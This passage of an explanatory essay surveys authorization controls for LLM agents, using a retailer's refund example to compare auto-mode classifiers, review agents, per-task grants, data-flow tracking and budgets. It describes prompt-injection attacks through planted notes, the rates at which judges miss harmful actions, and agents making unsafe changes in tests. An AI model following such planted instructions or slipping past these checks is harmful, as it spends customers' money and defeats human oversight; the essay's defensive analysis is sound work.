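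Anthropic has since changed the classifier and made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large.

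The same article reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That is weak evidence for the classifier, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even with permission checks turned off. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, the equivalent of auto mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

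*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how auto-review works in Codex. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a separate agent reviews any action that would go outside it. In a typical 10,000 actions, 720 need review and the reviewer denies seven. In four of those seven, Codex finds a safer way to continue.

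| Judge | Unwanted or harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's first tests | 17% of 52 real cases | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, tests by Ji and colleagues | 70.3% of those it examined | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% of attacks | 3.42% of tool calls affected, 0.25% failed |

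The rates show how much a judge's value depends on the requests it gets, though they aren't directly comparable. Of the retailer's 1,000 refund requests, 30 were unwanted. At Anthropic's first rates, a judge would miss about five of the 30 and block about four of the other 970. That is about nine errors, compared with 30 for permitting everything and 16 with the ticket attribute. The judge would still cost more than the ticket attribute, about $628 against $412, because it would miss more unwanted refunds. At the rates of Ji and colleagues, it would make about 330 errors and cost more than having no check.

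### Whether inferred intent should grant access

Suppose the retailer keeps its refund policy and adds a judge. It could require both to approve a refund, so that the judge can only restrict what the policy permits. A planted note that misleads the judge might then get the customer $180, but never $900, because the policy doesn't permit it. If the retailer also let the judge approve refunds that the policy doesn't permit, a planted note with a made-up approval from a manager might get the customer $900.

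In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues for restriction because an attacker can shape inferred intent through the text that the agent reads. Inferred intent can still inform an assessment of risk, but Silverlock's model fixes the limits of a task at the start, and nothing that happens during the task can widen them.

Several recent designs follow the same principle. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a classifier can stop some automatic approvals or require human review, but it can't supply a missing permission. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) let a model draft short-lived permissions. A fixed program checks these permissions, which can only narrow the user's own authority. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model to answer narrow questions, such as whether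 an email faithfully summarises a document, and the answers can only tighten a policy.

The case for letting a model grant access, as well as restrict it, is that access policies are hard to write. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users can't specify in advance every permission an agent may need, and that many decisions depend on meaning. If the model can only restrict access, somebody has to make the underlying permissions broad enough for every task. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) describe Google's plan for an "access bubble" that grows and shrinks with what a person or agent needs at the moment. They want to reduce the excess permissions that agents inherit from their users, while fixed rules would still set a minimum level of security.

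In tests, AgentBouncer stopped every attack when it used only its fixed list of permitted accesses, but agents completed just 8.24% of their tasks. When the model could also grant further access, agents completed 72.94% of their tasks and 10.59% of attacks succeeded. A longer list would have narrowed the gap, though Joos and Pradel argue that no fixed list suits open-ended work.

Stricter checks can also block lawful requests. Jing and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on 1,215 access requests, and it wrongly approved one. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard as a second reviewer that could only refuse removed that error but blocked 171 lawful requests. At the retailer's costs, preventing the error would save $120, while blocking the lawful requests would waste $684.

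Silverlock writes that the Cloudflare and Google approaches fit together, since a smaller set of possible actions leaves the judge with less to decide. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it handles only actions that already needed approval. But a person used to give that approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorization, and the reviewer decides what counts as enough.

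Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. The retailer could similarly divide its own actions by how much harm a mistake would do. Opening the warehouse log unnecessarily does little harm, so a language model could approve it. A $900 refund is hard to recover, so that request could go to a person, however well it seemed to fit the employee's message.

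## Granting authority per task and tracking its use

A judge that checks every call has to be right every time. The retailer could instead decide once, at the start of a run, what that run may do, and use fixed rules to enforce the decision. Zhou and Zhang call the result a grant. It gives an agent part of the user's authority for one task, under stated conditions, and never more than the organisation's policy allows.

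The two agents that each tried to refund $120 at 11:00 on Monday could receive different grants. The agent whose customer had asked for the money could receive a grant for one refund of at most $120 on that customer's order, which would expire when the run ended. The agent summarising complaints could receive a grant only to read the week's complaints.

| Call | Refund policy | Grant for the run |
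|---|---|---|
| First agent refunds the customer who asked | Permit | Permit |
| First agent then refunds a different customer $120 | Permit | Deny |
| Second agent refunds a customer while summarising complaints | Permit | Deny |

Each run now has its own grant, so the two requests no longer have the same attributes. Whoever writes the grant must still judge what the run is for, but can do so before the agent reads any planted note, as with a purpose in the login token. The refund policy still applies as an outer limit, so a mistaken grant for $900 would have no effect.

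### Permissions that belong to a task

Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, based the idea on signatures on paper forms. When a sales clerk signs an order, the signature enables certain actions for a limited time. In ordinary access control, by contrast, anyone with a permission can use it any number of times, whatever the state of the work. Their model adds two items to each permission:

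*P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS*.

*S*, *O* and *A* are the subjects, objects and actions of ordinary access control. *U* sets how many times and for how long the permission can be used, and *AS* is the authorization step that the permission belongs to, equivalent to a signature. The first agent's permission might be (support agent, this order, refund, one use, this ticket). Each use lowers the count, and the system withdraws the permission when the count reaches zero. The system can also put a step on hold, so a fraud analyst could suspend the refund for ten minutes without anyone having to issue a new grant.

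Fleming and colleagues start from a simpler version, in which a task *t* maps to tools and to operations on those tools:

*Π = {(s, x) | s ∈ tools(t), x ∈ operations(t, s)}*.

For the late parcel, *Π* might contain (order database, read), (courier's record, read) and (mail, send). The refund tool isn't in the set, so the $180 refund fails. The task for the customer who is owed $120 does require the refund tool. But the pair (refund tool, execute) would permit a refund of any size on any order, so the grant also needs conditions on the arguments and a limit on the number of uses.

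Somebody also has to supply the mapping. Traditional systems look it up in a database of known tasks. This works for a company with 30 standard procedures, but an employee can ask an agent to do something that isn't in the database.

### Writing a policy for each request

Conseca and Progent use a language model to write the policy for each request and ordinary code to enforce it. The policy depends on the model's judgement, but the code applies it the same way every time.

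Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) developed Conseca at Google and describe it in *Contextual Agent Security*. Conseca gives the model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, this context included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails or files, so text planted in an email can't change the policy. Trusting more context makes the policy more accurate but gives attackers more ways in, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could contain an instruction.

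For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what patterns the arguments must match, and a reason in plain English. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice if the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting anything. The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the pattern accepts any work.com address. Someone who read only the reasons before approving the policy would think it stricter than it is.

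Developers can ask users to approve a policy before the run starts. In the prototype, nobody can widen it after that. An agent that is refused permission is told why and can try something else.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each five times.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
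|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| Fixed, allows no changes | 0.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from a test with one planted email, which asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A single attack is little evidence of security. The completion figures are more informative, and they suggest that a policy written for the task prevents about as much useful work as a crude ban on deletion.

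A fixed policy has trouble with requests like "do what my manager's email asks", because the model has to write the rules without reading the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the run. In the 2026 version, the initial policy is based on the request and the list of tools. After each call, a model decides whether the policy needs an update, without seeing the call's result. If an update is needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

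In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

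A solver, like the one that compares Cedar policies, checks each proposal. If *calls(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*calls(P′) ⊆ calls(P)*.

Any other change needs approval, from a person or from a rule the user has configured. A model that followed the planted instruction could propose permission to forward the inbox but couldn't grant it.

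When GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded under Progent, compared with 39.9% without it. On ASB, another benchmark, 3.9% succeeded instead of 70.3%. In those tests the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check contributed nothing and the figures measure how well the model writes policies. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, it fell to 0%.

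*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the objection that text planted in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its own policy. The solver addresses this only if the approver sometimes refuses. The AgentDojo tests also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, so they give little evidence about unnecessary reading.

### Tracking where a value came from

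Both systems check one call at a time. A call to send a message contains the recipient's address but not where the agent found it, so the check treats an address from a planted note the same as one from the customer's record. If the grant names the exact address, its origin hardly matters. But the retailer may not know the address when it writes the grant, and a rule that accepts any customer's address will also accept the wrong customer's.

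CaMeL restricts where data may flow. As Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, a planning model that never sees untrusted data writes a program in a limited form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values depend on untrusted inputs. For the late parcel, the program might be:

```
order  = read_order(48213)
record = read_courier_record(order.tracking_number)
reply  = draft_reply(record)
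send_message(order.customer_email, reply)
```

The customer's planted note is now only data inside `order`, so it can't add a fifth line that pays a refund. Before making a tool call, the interpreter can also check the history of each value against a policy. The retailer could require that the recipient come from the order's email field and that the reply depend only on the courier's record. If another customer's details got into the reply, the interpreter would trace them to their source record and block the reply. A check on the finished message alone would have to recognise those details from the text.

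False data can still do harm without changing the program. If the courier's record contained planted text, the reply might promise the customer $180. Strict flow rules also block useful work, such as replying to a customer who writes "please answer at my office address". Someone with authority then has to allow the less trusted address through, which researchers call endorsement.

Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. In the MetaPermit tests, one model completed almost no open-ended tasks with CaMeL. Tracking also has to continue across runs. If a caller persuades one agent to change the email address on an order, a later run will read the new address from the right field. The interpreter will reject the address only if the database has recorded who supplied it.

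### Permissions depend on the plan

A grant limited to what a plan needs can still be too broad if the plan uses more access than the task requires. Suppose an agent proposes to find the late parcel by downloading all of the day's shipments and sending them to an outside analytics service. Every permission it requests may be necessary for that plan, even though another agent could find the parcel by reading one courier's record.

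Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well. For a goal *g*, let *Π_q(g)* be the plans that achieve it with at least quality *q*. Let *A(π)* be the permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

*π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G*.

If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each one requires. There may be no clearly best plan, for instance if one reads sensitive records locally and another sends harmless ones to an outside company. If no plan qualifies, the agent can propose a specific addition to the grant, offer a more modest result or ask what the user wants.

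MiniScope, one of the surveyed systems, selects permissions after an agent has proposed a plan, so it could approve the bulk download by granting exactly the permissions the download needs. Prudentia uses the policies while the agent is still forming its plan, so the agent has a chance to avoid the download.

An agent often can't tell which plan will work until it has gathered some information. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first. The late-parcel agent could start with permission to read the order and the courier's record, then request access to the warehouse log only if the courier's record didn't include a reason for the delay.

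### Evidence and the authority to enlarge a grant

Information that arrives during a run can settle a choice that the grant left open. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a grant permits sending a summary to the partner company's contact, and a trusted directory lists Alice as that contact. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy Bob. The agent can use the directory entry as evidence for a choice within the grant, but copying Bob would require a larger grant, which only somebody with the right authority can approve.

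The retailer could write a grant for "one refund on the order this ticket concerns" and use the order database to identify that order. If the customer writes that a second order also arrived broken, that may be true, and the agent should probably pass the message on, but the message doesn't authorize a second refund.

Limiting the form of an answer doesn't solve this. A system might let an outside source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a report is ready for release. One word leaves little room for a planted instruction, but a "yes" could still send confidential data out of the company. The source needs the authority to approve the release, however short its answer.

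Progent enforces part of this distinction by requiring approval for every expansion. It treats narrowing as safe because narrowing only removes permissions, but a narrowing can still be wrong. Suppose a grant allows one refund on any of a customer's three orders, and a planted note causes the model to restrict the grant to the most expensive one. The solver accepts the narrower policy because one order is a subset of three. If the agent later identifies the right order, refunding it will count as an expansion and require approval.

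### Budgets and usage control

The refund policy limits each refund to $500 but doesn't limit the number of refunds. Ten refunds of $450 each satisfy it and cost the retailer $4,500. To limit the total, the system has to record how much the agent has already refunded.

Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, extended access control in 2004 to cover attributes that change as a result of access, which they call mutable. An agent's role is immutable in this sense, because only an administrator can change it. Its remaining refund budget is mutable, because every refund reduces it. Their example of prepaid credit for digital media has the right form for a budget:

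*allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r)*

*before use: credit(s) := credit(s) − value(o, r)*.

Here *s* is the subject, *o* is the object and *r* is the right the subject wants to use. The arrow means that a request needs enough credit, but other rules may still refuse it. With a budget of $500, the first $450 refund leaves $50, so the second one fails. The budget caps the cost of unwanted refunds, but it doesn't distinguish them from wanted ones.

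Park and Sandhu also allow updates during or after use. A later update suits a service that charges by the minute, since nobody knows the price until the customer stops. With refunds, another request could be approved against the old balance before the update happens.

Even an update before use can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the budget is $500, the agents have spent $300, and two of them each request $150.

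| | Check first, update afterwards | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A requests $150 | finds $200 left, passes | reserves $150, leaving $50 |
| Agent B requests $150 | finds $200 left, passes | finds $50 left, fails |
| Total after both requests | $600 | $450 |

Each request is valid on its own. The second column avoids the error through atomic reservation, which means nothing else can happen between checking the balance and setting the money aside. Park and Sandhu leave such locking to implementers of their model. *Specifying a Usage Control System* lists concurrency among the challenges of describing exactly what such a system should do, and finds that changing attributes make the description considerably more complex than for ordinary ABAC.

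Delegation can produce the same error regardless of timing. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent has authority to buy one item and gives two helper agents permission to buy one each. Both helpers obey their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the helpers have to draw on a shared limit.

### Retries and revocation

Suppose the payment system receives a $150 refund request and then the connection times out. If the payment went through, sending the request again may pay the customer twice. The usual protection is to give the refund an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the payment system can recognise a repeat.

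This works well for the retailer's nightly job, which resends the same request. But an agent may respond to the timeout by splitting the refund into two payments of $75 or by issuing store credit through another tool. Zhou and Zhang point out that the new calls don't share the original identifier. The retailer therefore has to keep the $150 reserved until the payment system reports what happened. Releasing the money too soon can let the agents exceed the budget, and never releasing it prevents them from making refunds that customers are owed.

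Revoking a grant midway through a task is also harder than denying the next call. Usage control can recheck a condition during an access and stop the access if the condition fails. But if an employee cancels the task, the effect of revoking the grant depends on how much the agent has already done.

| Situation at 14:12 | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the record | Block the read |
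| The agent has read the record | Restrict later use and disclosure, if the system tracks the data |
| The refund request is with the payment system | Block a retry, while cancellation depends on the payment system |
| The customer has received a message | Nothing |

### When the request changes

Employees often change one detail of a task without cancelling the rest. If the system keeps the old approval, the agent may act on something the employee no longer wants, but if it discards the approval, the employee has to confirm everything again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) records which parts of an approval depend on which others, so that a change affects only the parts that depend on it.

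In their example, a user authorises flights for two passengers, then changes passenger B's travel date. The system drops B's old flight but keeps the authority to book for passenger A. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user set a $100 limit, the system asks only whether to raise B's limit. A user can raise their own price limit this way but can't waive an airline rule.

An agent may need approval for an action's consequences as well as for the action itself. For example, to cancel an order on which a customer has paid $80, the agent must get approval for the cancellation and for the refund, including where the money will go and when. The agent can use this approval for only one cancellation.

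Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks with three models and a simulated user. Agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of the 492 runs without protection and in eight runs with the graph. The researchers also tested Progent, which had trouble with the retail tasks.

| Retail tasks completed | No protection | Progent | Authorization Closure Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
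| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.7% | 63.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 67.5% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 80.7% | 57.9% | 82.5% |

The comparison somewhat favors the graph, because its developers wrote the rules for each tool by hand from the benchmark's policies, while Progent generated its own. A company with 40 tools would have to do the same work and repeat it whenever a tool changed. Still, the table suggests that per-task authority needn't greatly reduce the number of completed tasks if the rules are good.

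A second test changed permissions or facts before checking a recorded action. When the user would answer at most four questions, the graph led to a correct and safe outcome in 91.7% of cases. Asking about every missing item reduced that to 69.4%, and restarting the approval from scratch reduced it to 25.0%. Reusing old approvals without checking them led to unsafe actions in 702 cases.

The graph rechecks everything just before the agent acts. A fraud flag that appears after this check will stop the refund only if the payment system can test for it.

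### Approvals and mistaken grants

Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, and conclude that the burden on users is low. The burden also depends on how many updates each run has. If a run has ten updates, and each independently has a 6% chance of needing approval, about 46% of runs would require a user's approval at least once. A person who sees such requests all day may approve them as readily as Claude Code's users did.

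Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. An employee who has approved a replacement shouldn't have to approve the stock check, the new order and the shipping label separately. The employee could then receive requests mainly for authority the grant doesn't already include, with an explanation of whether a less intrusive plan exists. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies written for the task to cause much less approval fatigue than general ones, but they haven't tested this.

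The grant itself may also be wrong, since a model that reads "sort out this complaint" has to guess whether to allow a refund. If the grant omits a refund that's needed, the agent gets stuck and somebody notices, but if it allows one that's unwanted, the run will probably look normal.

Progent reduced completed retail tasks by 28% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If grants blocked the same share of the retailer's 970 wanted refunds, at the invented cost of $4 each, the retailer would lose about $1,090. Assuming the grants also stopped all 30 unwanted refunds, this would be far less than the $3,600 cost of permitting everything but more than the $412 cost with the ticket attribute. A failed task isn't always a refused refund, so the true figure could be quite different. The retailer would probably do better to write the grants for its most common tasks by hand and have a model draft only the unusual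 ones.

### Wrong calls inside a correct grant

Suppose the grant allows exactly what the employee intended, which is one refund of at most $120 on the right order and one message to the customer. The agent can still refund $120 when the broken item cost $40. It can also refund a customer who has just accepted a replacement, unless somebody revokes the grant in time. The message can go to the right person but contain a colleague's private comments about them, or a promise the retailer won't keep.

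Limiting the agent to one message prevents it from flooding the customer's inbox but doesn't control what the message contains. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. In their example, an attacker persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product when several products would meet the user's request. The user asked for a purchase, and the grant covers it.

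The retailer could rule out the $120 refund on a $40 item by writing $40 into the grant. But somebody would first have to read the complaint, identify the broken item and look up its price, which is most of the work the employee wanted the agent to do.
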